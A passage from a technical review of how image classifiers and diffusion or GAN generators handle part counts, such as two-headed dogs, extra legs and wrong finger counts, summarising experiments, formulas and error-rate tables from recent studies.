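For one left-facing head, $L=1$ and $R=0$, so the response is 1. If the dog also has a right-facing head, $L$ and $R$ are both 1. With $c=1$, the response is then 0, so the circuit doesn't respond to the two-headed dog. With $c=0.5$, the response is 1, the same as for a normal dog. With $c=0.2$, it is 1.6, so the second head increases the response.

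Even strong inhibition would lower the response to only some two-headed dogs. If both heads face left, $R$ stays at 0 and nothing lowers the response. The circuit then responds at two positions, and GoogLeNet's averaging can add the responses together. Inhibition also depends on distance, because each unit receives input from only a limited region. The circuit detects which way heads face but not which dog they belong to, so if it suppresses two nearby heads on one dog, it might equally suppress the heads of two normal dogs standing nose to nose.

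Olah and colleagues did not test the circuit with a second head. They also mention more direct connections that let eyes, fur and snouts influence the later head units while bypassing the left and right pathways, so a suppressed head could still contribute to the score. Their evidence comes largely from reading weights, which avoids some of the problems with judging a network by its optimised pictures, but they did use such pictures, along with photographs, to work out what each unit responds to. The circuits make it hard to argue that GoogLeNet stores only a list of parts, but they don't show that it limits the number of parts.

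### Networks learn arrangement when they need it

Networks may use arrangement for some pictures and not for others, which would explain why the circuits seem to contradict BagNet and the Frankensteins. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested this by training convolutional networks with receptive fields of 11 to 227 pixels, then attaching a second network that could combine responses from across the picture. In some tests, they shuffled the positions of the responses first. The second network then received the same detected parts in the wrong places, without the artificial edges that come from shuffling squares of a photograph.

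Shuffling greatly reduced accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which have no colour or texture, but had a relatively weak effect on photographs of animals in 50 categories. The researchers also trained versions of the second network on responses that they always shuffled in the same way. For animals and for ImageNet, these versions did no better than the original network alone, while a second network given the correct arrangement did slightly better. Convolutional networks can evidently learn how distant parts fit together, but this helps them little when fur and faces already identify the animal. Farahat and colleagues found that the networks learned arrangement only up to an intermediate scale, which is more consistent with units that detect a head on a neck than with a plan of the whole body.

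Arrangement is useful for recognising faces, because everyone has the same features and their spacing helps to tell people apart. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces detected changes to a face's layout as well as to its features.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which show, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are identical, a network can name both pictures correctly only by using the arrangement. A diffusion model creates each pair by removing noise from a single picture while a program keeps track of both orders. At each step, the model calculates one change that would make the first order look more like a wolf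 and another that would make the second look more like an elephant, and the program combines the two changes.

A network scored a point only if it named both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time, and BagNet scored close to that. The best of the 86 networks tested came close to human performance, and all of these were vision transformers that had learned from captions or from images without labels. Two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on category labels and the other, SigLIP, on images with text, had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%). But the first got 24% of the pairs right and SigLIP got 78%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement.

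Training networks on pictures with misleading textures made them rely more on shape than texture in tests like the one with the cat in elephant skin, but it hardly improved their scores on the anagrams. A network can stop relying on texture without getting better at relating parts to one another.

Doshi and colleagues also looked at how DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, solved 61% of the pairs. Transformers exchange information between patches of the picture in a step called attention. The score fell sharply when the researchers limited attention in the middle layers to patches at most two steps apart, but barely changed when they blocked only the nearby patches. DINOv2 therefore needs to compare distant regions, which BagNet can't do.

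Classifiers that use arrangement in some pictures don't always do so in others that people find easy. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 networks on objects whose outlines had been broken into short fragments, and the great majority failed to recognise them. The networks that did better had usually been trained on more data.

A high score on the anagrams also doesn't imply that a network limits the number of heads an animal can have. Rearranging the pieces turns a wolf into an elephant, so the network has to use the arrangement to get the name right. But a wolf with a second head is still a wolf, so the network can name it correctly without checking the number of heads. An experiment with polygons comes closer to testing whether networks can count the parts of one individual. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*,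 Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) retrained convolutional networks to judge which of two polygons had more sides. The networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but did no better than chance on new polygons with six to ten. People learned the rule from a few examples and applied it to the new polygons. The networks had apparently learned something about the particular shapes rather than how to compare the number of sides.

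### Adding and removing a head

A direct test would start with photographs of single animals in full view and change the number of heads or legs. Nguyen and colleagues erased repeated motifs from computer-generated patterns, and Ouarti and Carmona pasted fragments onto a black background, but neither experiment gave a recognisable animal an extra head. The studies with shuffled squares, Frankensteins and anagrams moved parts without adding or removing any.

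To test heads, each photograph would need at least three versions: the original, one with a second head attached to the body, and one with the same second head elsewhere in the picture, as if another dog were looking out from behind a bush. Suppose the original gets a class score of 10, the version with the detached head 12, and the version with the attached head 11. Without the detached version, someone would conclude that the network rewards extra heads. But the second head adds 2 as evidence for "dog", and attaching it to the body subtracts 1. If the network registered only parts, both edited versions should score about 12.

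Researchers would have to use many photographs, mirror them and try several positions for both the attached and the detached head, because Ouarti and Carmona found that a fragment's position can greatly change its effect. They would also need to cut out the original head and put it back, to check whether the editing itself affects the score. Ideally, they would record class scores as well as probabilities, since a probability near 100% hardly moves, and combine the dog breeds so that a shift from "beagle" to "basset" doesn't look like doubt about whether the animal is a dog.

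Legs need a different comparison because a missing leg is normal if something hides it. One version of the image should hide a leg behind a rock or tall grass, and another should show only background where the leg was. A network that is sensitive to anatomy might respond differently to the two, while one that only counts visible legs should respond the same way to both. For a fifth leg, the control is again the same leg placed so that it plausibly belongs to a second, mostly hidden animal.

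The choice of classifiers matters too. BagNet should penalize an attached head only for what its small patches can detect at the join. With GoogLeNet, an experimenter could record the left- and right-facing head units while changing the second head's direction. Comparing the two versions of ResNet-50 would separate the effect of training from that of design. Testing SigLIP and DINOv2 would show whether networks that are good at judging arrangement also penalize an extra part.

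A two-headed dog is still a dog, so the networks might detect the extra head even if none of their class scores fell. To test this, researchers could train a readout on each network's internal responses to separate normal animals from edited ones, then try it on new species and editing methods. If a readout trained only on dogs recognised a two-headed horse, and didn't mistake two horses side by side for a two-headed one, the network would have to carry some information about which head belongs to which body.

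## Do image generators learn a number that never varies in training?

Training puts more pressure on a generator than on a classifier to learn how many legs a cat has, because it penalises the generator for pictures that differ from the training photographs. But photographs are a poor test of whether the generator has learned the number, because one that draws a three-legged cat may be accurately imitating photographs in which one leg is hidden.

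A cleaner experiment trains a generator on images that all show the same number of objects in full view, while other properties, such as position and colour, vary. The researcher then counts the objects in the generator's new images. A different number from the one in training is an error, because no training image showed it.

### Six dots and three squares

The first such experiments used types of generator that diffusion models have since largely replaced. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders on images that all had the same number of coloured dots, which never overlapped. Three people counted the dots in the generated images. Generators trained on six dots produced four to nine, with a slight bias towards too many. The spread was wider for larger numbers, as it is when monkeys judge how many dots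 they see. The training sets contained 100,000 to a million images, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the errors.

The team also trained models on sets that mixed two numbers. With two and ten objects, the results resembled a blend of what training on each number alone would give. With two and four, images of three objects became especially likely, although no training image showed three. Number therefore behaved like a continuous property. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for the proportion of red in a disc, where training on 30% and 40% made 35% the most likely result.

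In *Evaluating the distribution learning capabilities of GANs*, Rege and Monteleoni (2019) trained GANs on an apparently easier task. Each of the 5,000 tiny training images had three identical squares that never overlapped or rotated, so only their positions varied. The GANs drew anywhere from zero to five squares. Rege and Monteleoni concluded that GANs can't count, much as Goodfellow had remarked about animals in 2016. But GANs trained on images of a single square mostly drew one square, and they drew extra squares less often when the training square was 16 pixels wide instead of 4. The researchers judged the images by eye and gave no error rates.

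Independent errors on each object would explain why one square is easier than three and why the spread grows with the number. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of leaving out each object and a 10% chance of drawing it twice. It would get the total right 80% of the time with one object, 56% with three and 39% with six, including the cases where an omission and a duplicate cancel out. Neither team tested whether the errors were independent.

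### Counting fingers in diffusion models

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured counting errors using three training sets. One contained 30,000 images of white triangles, squares and pentagons on a black background. Another contained 30,000 computer-rendered images of mugs, apples and clocks on a wooden table. In both sets, an image had at least one object and at most one of each kind, so two apples or an empty table counted as an error. The third set, the only one in which the number never varied, contained 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five fingers.

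The researchers used other networks to count. For the shapes, they trained a ResNet-50 on more than 400,000 images with zero to three of each shape, and it counted correctly over 99.9% of the time. They built the counter for household objects in the same way. For hands, one network set aside images that were too blurred or deformed to count, and another located the fingertips. When three people checked 500 images, they found that the first network was right more than 96% of the time and the second more than 99%. But any hand with five fingers would pass, even one with an extra thumb and a missing little finger.

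The error rates depend on how the model removes the noise. The original method, called DDPM, takes 1,000 small steps and adds a little fresh noise after each one. Faster methods, called solvers, take fewer, larger steps and add no noise. A first-order solver treats the direction of change as constant during a step, while a second-order solver allows it to change somewhat. The table gives the percentage of images with errors. Its last column gives the error rate for hands after excluding those too malformed to count.

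| Method and steps | Shapes | Household objects | Hands, wrong number | Hands, too malformed to count | Wrong number among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| First-order, 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Second-order, 25 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Second-order, 100 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| DDPM, 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

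Fu and colleagues concluded that more solver steps make hands look better but tend to produce more counting errors. For the first-order solver, most of this increase comes from dividing the wrong counts by all the images, including the malformed ones. When fewer hands are malformed, more are countable, so more can have the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the first-order solver's error rate rose by only half a percentage point between 25 and 100 steps. The second-order solver's share of malformed hands hardly changed, so its error rate rose by about one point under either calculation. The extra steps reduced errors for shapes and household objects but not for fingers.

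The starting noise mattered a little. A model normally starts from pure noise, but the noisiest images in its training still contain a faint trace of the original image. When the researchers started from training images with that much noise added, errors on shapes fell from 3.5% to 2.4% with 25 first-order steps, while errors on hands fell only from 13.0% to 12.7%.

The Fréchet Inception distance, the usual measure of image quality, was also a poor guide to counting errors. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The distance correlated closely with the share of malformed hands, but its correlation with counting errors was positive in some datasets and negative in others. A developer who selects models by this measure could therefore choose one that produces better-looking hands but still gets the number of fingers wrong.

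Because error rates were lower for simple shapes, Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with its mask, a silhouette showing which pixels belong to the hand. With 50 second-order steps, wrong counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7%. The new model also trained for 120,000 steps instead of 80,000, which may account for some of the gain. When they adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a similar way, wrong counts fell from 33.6% to 28.4% with 25 first-order steps but rose from 36.3% to 41.5% with 100.

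### Must a smooth generator make mistakes?

One explanation for wrong counts is that generators are smooth functions, while correct images fall into separate groups. In a GAN, a small change in the random input produces a small change in the image. If two inputs give images in different groups, moving gradually from one input to the other must therefore produce some images that belong to neither group. Rege and Monteleoni made this argument about GANs trained on separate clusters of points, and those GANs did place some points between the clusters.

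The argument shows that wrong images must exist, but they could be very rare. For example, suppose a generator's input $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output is $kz$ cut off at −1 and 1, and only −1 and 1 are correct. If $k=10$, about 8% of the outputs are wrong, and if $k=1000$, only about 0.08% are. The error rate depends on how steeply the output can change between the groups.

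*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of error in diffusion models. A model trained on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3 generated some numbers in the gaps, where the training data had practically none. The paper calls this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster. Errors became rarer with more training data, wider gaps or more denoising steps.

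The difficulty lies in a guess that the model makes at every step, about what the data looked like before the noise. If the correct values are −1 and 1, both equally likely, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best guess from a noisy value $x$ is

$$\hat x_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

As the noise shrinks, this curve turns into a jump from −1 to 1. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $x=0.1$, the best guess is 0.99. A network that had learned only the gentler curve $\tanh(5x)$ would output 0.46, which lies between the two correct values. When Aithal and colleagues replaced their network's outputs with the exact best guesses, the model no longer generated any numbers in the gaps, so in this simple case the network's smoothness caused the errors.

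A value near the midpoint can get stuck there if nothing pushes it to one side. According to *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026), the fresh noise in DDPM can push it away, while DDIM, the first-order solver in the table, adds no noise. This may be why DDPM made the fewest counting errors, but DDPM also took at least ten times as many steps as the solvers.

In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by changing the network's smoothness. With three clusters of numbers, making the network smoother increased the errors, and so did giving it less data. They then added a training penalty for excessive smoothness. In one type of diffusion model, this reduced errors on simple shapes from 29.5% to 3.0%. Errors fell from 22.4% to 2.3% on images of playing cards, where the number of symbols has to match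 the card's value, and from 23.3% to 5.2% on hands. In another type, which works on compressed images, errors on hands fell only from 19.7% to 16.5%.

These results support the explanation, but the new term usually improved overall image quality too, so it may have prevented errors in other ways. The team also measured how far the network's output for hands was from the mathematically correct one, and that distance accounted for 44% of the variation in the error rate.

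Bhosale and colleagues also offer a proof, which is weaker than it looks. For an image at distance $\delta$ from the nearest region of correct images, they show that the model's probability density is at least

$$C\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\frac{L}{2}\delta^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the lowest density at the edge of that region. $S$ is the greatest steepness of the logarithm of the density, and $L$ limits how quickly that steepness can change. A smoother model has a smaller $L$ and so a higher minimum. But this is only a minimum. Increasing $L$ allows wrong images to become rarer without guaranteeing that they will.

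### Squares that can slide

The three squares are a problem for this explanation, because the correct images don't form separate groups. The squares can slide from any arrangement to any other without their number changing. A continuous generator could therefore produce every arrangement and always draw three squares. The training squares moved in whole pixels, so the generator might have to blur the edges between two positions, but it wouldn't have to draw a fourth square.

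The explanation might still work if "between" means something else, such as an average of two images. Averaging an image with a square on the left and an image with a square on the right gives two half-bright squares. If the model then brightens both, the result has one square too many, and if it darkens both, one too few. Aithal and colleagues define mode interpolation as a weighted average of this kind, but for shapes they say it happens in the model's internal responses instead of in the pixels.

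The training images had three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape was present half the time. In about 5% of the generated images, a shape appeared twice. The researchers then mapped the responses of the network's middle layer in two dimensions. Images with a square at the top formed one region, images with a square at the bottom formed another, and images with a square in both places fell between them.

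But a square can slide from the top of its column to the bottom. If the training images included squares at heights in between, the model was trained on correct images that connect the two regions and still produced wrong ones. The map shows where the errors lie inside the network, but not why the model draws two squares instead of one in the middle. The same problem applies to extra fingers, which Aithal and colleagues present as another example, since fingers can also move without their number changing.

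The team found that the model's guess about the finished picture fluctuated more during part of the denoising in images with the wrong number of shapes. Discarding the images with the largest fluctuations removed 95% of the wrong ones and kept 95% of the correct ones. For hands, it removed 80% of the wrong images and kept 81% of the correct ones. The denoising process therefore carries some information about whether the number is wrong.

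*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that counting can fail even when there are no gaps between the correct images. The researchers trained diffusion models on rendered scenes of one to ten spheres and told the models how many each scene contained. For any number, the spheres could be anywhere as long as they didn't hide one another. With 2,000 training images, the models almost always produced the requested number, mainly by reproducing the training images. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images, which were too many to memorise, and recovered with 100,000.

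When the researchers confined each sphere to a small area of a fixed layout, accuracy improved greatly for every size of training set, so the main difficulty seems to have been learning a rule that holds across a huge number of arrangements. With 10,000 images, accuracy peaked early and then declined, even though the model's error in removing noise, which training minimises, kept falling. In a version that also specified a colour, the model usually drew one sphere too many or too few for combinations absent from training, much like the spread around six dots.

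*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits sliding objects better. The researchers estimate the number of independent ways a generated image could vary slightly and still be something the model would produce. An image of three sliding squares can vary in six ways, because each square can move in two directions, and an image of four squares can vary in eight. In a test on generated hands, hands with errors tended to have higher estimates. The researchers suggest that the model has acquired false degrees of freedom, such as a variable number of fingers.

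Their correction, which reduces this estimate near the end of denoising, lowered the share of faulty hands from 29.3% to 9.0% and the error rate on simple shapes from 25.8% to 9.4%. On animal faces, the rate fell only from 6.9% to 5.9%, which is within the margin of error. The idea explains extra objects more easily than missing ones, because two squares can vary in only four ways. However, a half-drawn finger might add a degree of freedom if the model could make it more or less distinct.

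Before any correction, error rates on simple shapes varied widely between studies. Aithal and colleagues reported about 5%, Sobieski and colleagues 25.8%, and Bhosale and colleagues 29.5% with one model and 7.2% with another. On their own similar images, Fu and colleagues got 0.6% with DDPM. The studies defined errors somewhat differently, but the range suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how each model was built and trained.

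### Training against wrong counts

In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with six dots, and an ordinary GAN produced anywhere from two to eight. When they trained the discriminator with additional fake images of four, five and seven dots, the GAN kept to six. The method also worked for rendered scenes of two objects, with scenes of one and three objects as the additional fakes.

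If $G$ is the distribution of the generator's images, the discriminator's fakes in the new method come from the mixture

$$\lambda G+(1-\lambda)N,$$

where $N$ stands for the images with wrong counts. Suppose 5% of the generator's images have seven dots. Normally, 5% of the fakes then show the discriminator that seven is wrong. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, a value the team used in some experiments with photographs, and $N$ contains equal shares of four, five and seven dots, this rises to about 26%. The discriminator then has much more reason to learn the difference between six dots and seven, and it can push the generator away from seven.

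Sinha and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, a generator trained with the extra fakes would still reproduce the training images' distribution, provided that none of those fakes could be a real training image. The ordinary GAN therefore already had the right objective, but its training didn't achieve it.

The generator was still a continuous function after the remedy, so continuity alone can't have made the wrong counts unavoidable. The network was also capable of drawing six dots reliably. The likelier cause is that an ordinary discriminator penalises a seventh dot too little when all seven look right. Smoothness may still contribute, since stronger penalties could also train the generator to change more steeply where necessary.

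It is less clear that the discriminator learned to count. If all the dots are the same size, seven cover more of the image than six, so the discriminator could have relied on the total coloured area. This shortcut would work less well for the rendered objects, which varied in size. The discriminator probably didn't just memorise the wrong numbers, because images with two, three and eight dots also disappeared, even though it had received no extra examples of them.

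A diffusion model has no discriminator, but researchers can select its training images. Bhosale and colleagues generated 15,000 images of playing cards, discarded the faulty ones, added the rest to the training set and trained a new model from scratch. Over six rounds, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1%, though the growing training set may have helped too. When Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the previous model's unfiltered images of shapes, the share of images with repeated shapes grew each round.

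Doing the same for animals would require many realistic pictures of, say, five-legged cows. Sinha and colleagues made wrong examples more easily, by cutting photographs into quarters and shuffling the pieces. An ordinary discriminator gave nearly the same output for a real photograph as for its shuffled version. A discriminator trained with shuffled photographs as extra fakes clearly told them apart, and the generator's images became more realistic as measured by Fréchet Inception distance. The ordinary discriminator had thus put little pressure on the generator to arrange large parts correctly. The researchers didn't check whether the improved generator drew animals with the right number of legs.

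## Do generators draw extra limbs because they work on small regions?

If a generator draws each leg using only the few pixels around it, it can put three well-formed legs on one pair of trousers. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, developed this idea into a formula that predicts a diffusion model's pictures one by one, including some with the wrong number of limbs. Their broader aim was to explain why diffusion models draw anything new.

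### Why a perfect model would only copy

The noisy images in a diffusion model's training have the form

$$z=\sqrt{a}\times\text{image}+\sqrt{1-a}\times\text{noise}.$$

The signal level $a$ runs from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. Learning to predict the noise amounts to learning the score function, $\nabla_z\log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability density of noisy images at a given signal level. For each pixel, the score gives the rate at which $\log p(z)$ changes as the pixel's value increases. Each denoising step uses the score to move the image towards more probable images.

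For a finite training set, the ideal score has an exact formula. Any noisy image must have started as a training image, and the formula gives the probability of each one. The score moves the noisy image towards every training image in proportion to that image's probability. As the noisy image gets closer to one training image, that image becomes more probable and its pull gets stronger, so the process ends with an exact copy of it.

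A model that met its training objective perfectly would therefore never draw three-legged trousers unless the training set contained a pair, but it would also never draw a new pair of ordinary trousers. Both the originality and the mistakes must come from the network's failure to learn the ideal score.

### The best score a local network can learn

Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the change to a pixel depends only on the pixels in a neighbourhood around it. Equivariance means that the same rule applies at every position.

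They then worked out which function comes closest to the ideal score, by mean squared error, while having both properties. In simplified notation, its value at position $x$ is

$$s(x)=\sum_{p} w_p(x)\,\frac{\sqrt{a}\,p_0-z(x)}{1-a},\qquad w_p(x)=\frac{e^{-d_p(x)^2/2(1-a)}}{\sum_q e^{-d_q(x)^2/2(1-a)}}.$$

The sum runs over every patch $p$ of the chosen size, from every position in every training image. Here $p_0$ is the value of the patch's central pixel, and $z(x)$ is the current value of the pixel at $x$. The distance $d_p(x)$ measures how much the neighbourhood of $x$ differs from $\sqrt{a}$ times the patch. The weight $w_p(x)$ is the probability that the neighbourhood started as patch $p$, and the $q$ in its denominator runs over all the patches so that the weights add up to 1.

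Each pixel therefore moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that best match its surroundings. The ideal score instead compares whole images and uses the same weights for every pixel. With equivariance alone, the formula could produce only shifted copies of the training images. Locality allows distant pixels to move towards different training images, and Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

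They adjusted the formula for pixels near the edge of the picture. Most convolutional networks surround the picture with zeros, and a neighbourhood that includes some of these zeros shows how close its pixel is to the edge. The adjusted formula therefore compares that neighbourhood only with training patches from the same distance to the edge.

Each neighbourhood gets the best answer for a patch of its size, but together the answers may not form a sensible image. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses a similar calculation with patches five pixels wide, notes that combining exact local scores does not necessarily give the exact score of any distribution of whole images.

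### Two training images and thousands of new ones

Kamb and Ganguli's smallest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. With neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, there are only two kinds of training patch. Let black be −1 and white be 1, and let $S$ be the sum of the nine noisy values around a pixel. The probability that the neighbourhood came from the white image is then

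$$w_{\text{white}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\sqrt{a}\,S/(1-a)}}.$$

If $S=0.5$, a slight lean towards white, this probability is 0.80 at a signal level of 0.5 and 0.9999 at a signal level of 0.9. As the noise disappears, each pixel takes the majority colour in its neighbourhood, which includes the pixel itself. Kamb and Ganguli proved more generally that if the process settles down, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the pixel's own surroundings.

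Many pictures satisfy the majority rule. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy it because six of the nine pixels in each pixel's neighbourhood share its colour. A black square on white doesn't, because a corner pixel has only four black pixels in its neighbourhood, but a square four pixels wide with its corner pixels removed does.

A picture 32 pixels wide has room for 16 of these blobs, each in its own cell of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell can hold a blob or be empty, so there are at least $2^{16}$, or 65,536, valid pictures, with anywhere from 0 to 16 blobs. The rule determines what a blob can look like but doesn't limit how many there are.

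### Trousers with three legs

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained two small convolutional networks on pictures 28 or 32 pixels wide. One was an eight-layer ResNet with a receptive field at most 17 pixels wide. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them again. Its receptive field could cover the whole picture.

The region that affected a pixel shrank during generation. At each step, the researchers chose the patch size that made the formula's output best match the network's. The patches started large, were less than about five pixels wide during the last 30% of the process, and ended at 3 by 3 pixels.

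The networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, sometimes drew trousers with too many or too few legs, tops with three arms, and shoes with two toes. When the formula started from the same noise, it produced matching mistakes. According to Kamb and Ganguli, this happens because parts of the image more than a few pixels apart turn into sleeves or trouser legs without any information about the total number.

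A made-up example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose a pair of trousers has three places where a leg could go, and each place independently gets a leg with a probability of 2/3. The average is two legs, which is the correct number, but only 44% of the trousers have two, while 30% have three, 22% have one and 4% have none.

The formula matched the networks closely on all four sets of training images. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 pictures. $r^2$ measures how well the formula's pixel values match the network's, and 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, the last two columns give the match for the ideal score, which only copies training images.

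| Training images | Local formula, ResNet | Local formula, U-Net | Copying, ResNet | Copying, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

These results are impressive for a formula with no trained weights, although its patch sizes come from the trained networks. They are less conclusive about limbs. Copying a training image already matches the U-Net's clothing pictures with an $r^2$ of 0.80, probably because the garments are centred on a plain background. A picture could also match well overall and still have the wrong number of legs. Kamb and Ganguli showed six examples of matching mistakes but didn't report how often the formula and the network were both right or both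 wrong about the number of limbs.

The U-Net's result for faces comes from a version of the formula without equivariance, which compares each neighbourhood only with training patches from the same position. With equivariance, the match was 0.85. The U-Net also drew better-structured faces than the ResNet did. In CelebA, eyes and mouths are always in about the same place, so a network that can work out a pixel's position can draw two eyes without counting them. Jeong and colleagues' diffusion models likewise drew the right number of spheres more often when each sphere had its own small area. Position doesn't help in this way with a photograph of a running dog, because the dog's legs could be almost anywhere.

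### When does the extra leg appear?

Kamb and Ganguli blame locality late in the process, but much of the picture may already be settled by then. Under the noise schedule they used, the signal level 30% from the end is

$$a=\cos^2(0.3\times 90^\circ)\approx 0.79.$$

At that point the image has a weight of 0.89 and the noise 0.45. A trouser leg several pixels wide should already be visible, so the small patches may only sharpen an extra leg that began to form earlier.

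Work on larger models also suggests that errors begin before the last steps. *FreeScale* (2024), a method for making high-resolution pictures, treats the structure as almost fixed before the last few steps, which add only detail. *RODS* (2025) examined pictures of human and animal faces with visible errors and found that generation often started to go wrong in the middle.

This changes the timing but doesn't rule out locality as the cause. The ResNet's neighbourhoods are at most 17 pixels wide, so even in the middle of the process it can't relate the two sides of a 28-pixel-wide picture in a single step. Information can still travel further over several steps, as each pixel affects its neighbours and they affect theirs. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) studied this on a simple grid and on handwritten digits in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*. Early in generation,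 the statistical connection between distant pixels grew much as their theory predicted, with information spreading like a particle in random motion. In that theory, covering twice the distance takes four times as large a change in the signal level. A local network could therefore coordinate distant legs in principle, but it has limited time to do so.

A direct test would change the patch size in only one part of the process and count the legs. If wider patches in the last 30% of the process left the number of three-legged trousers unchanged, the late-stage explanation would be wrong.

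### What attention changes

Large image generators usually include self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other within a single step. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, credits it with keeping the whole image consistent. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with an existing U-Net that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. The median $r^2$ was 0.77, lower than for the networks without attention but well above the 0.48 for copying. They reused the patch sizes from the ResNet, so the formula might have done somewhat better with sizes fitted to this network.

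The network's pictures fell into three groups. Some closely resembled the formula's pictures and were just as incoherent. Others showed a recognisable object but looked little like the formula's pictures. In the largest group, the network's picture resembled the formula's patch mosaic but had a clearer object in it, often with a smoother background. Attention seems to turn the mosaic into a coherent object, though Kamb and Ganguli did not count limbs with and without attention.

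*Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) limited every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion to windows of 13 by 13 positions, and the model still drew coherent, high-quality images. But these windows are much larger than Kamb and Ganguli's patches. In a standard Stable Diffusion model, each position is at least 8 pixels wide, and in the coarsest layers a 13-wide window covers most or all of the picture. The result shows that the finer layers can work without attention between the most distant positions, but it doesn't show that five-pixel regions are enough.

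### Locality learned from photographs

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that replacing a convolutional network with a transformer wouldn't stop a generator from working on small regions, so convolution alone doesn't explain them. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured which input pixels affected the central output pixel. The regions were similar in both networks and shrank in the same way, although the transformer's attention could reach the whole picture from the start.

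Their explanation starts with the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums, known as the Wiener filter. The filter breaks an image into patterns of pixels that tend to vary together. Broad patterns of light and dark vary a lot across photographs, whereas fine patterns vary little. For a pattern with variance $\lambda^2$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the filter keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2}.$$

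When the noise variance is 1, the filter keeps 90% of the strength of a broad pattern with variance 9 but only 9% of a fine pattern with variance 0.1. It therefore estimates each pixel mostly from the broad patterns, which involve many other pixels. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, the filter keeps 99.9% and 91%, so each pixel's estimate depends mainly on that pixel's own noisy value. The region shrinks because the surrounding pixels are needed less, whatever the type of network.

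Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the photographs to see whether the regions would change too. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour, so that all the pixels in the W varied together, even those far apart. In a U-Net trained on these pictures, the region that affected a pixel took on the shape of the W. A network can evidently learn a link between distant pixels if they are correlated strongly enough in the training pictures.

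They then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions calculated from the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the new formula had an $r^2$ of 0.589 with a trained network, compared with 0.303 for Kamb and Ganguli's formula and 0.408 for the Wiener filter alone. A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, matched the first with an $r^2$ of 0.852. On centred faces, where the square patches erased eyes and blurred other features, the new formula also did better (0.902 against 0.795). These figures are not directly comparable with those Kamb and Ganguli reported, because the networks and the measure were different. But they show that the close match in the original tests doesn't hold for every convolutional network, and that even the best of these formulas leaves out much of what a trained network does. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) has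 since brought several of these formulas into a single framework.

The two accounts disagree about where locality comes from, but either could explain an extra leg. If Lukoianov and colleagues are right, the problem is harder to fix by changing the network. From correlations between pairs of pixels, a model could learn that both trouser legs have the same colour without learning that there are two of them.

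*Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that when the dependencies in the data are local, the error from using only values in a nearby region shrinks exponentially as that region grows. This suggests that a local method suits grass or fur better than legs, since the number of legs on one side of an animal's body limits how many there can be on the other.

### When the model can relate distant parts but doesn't

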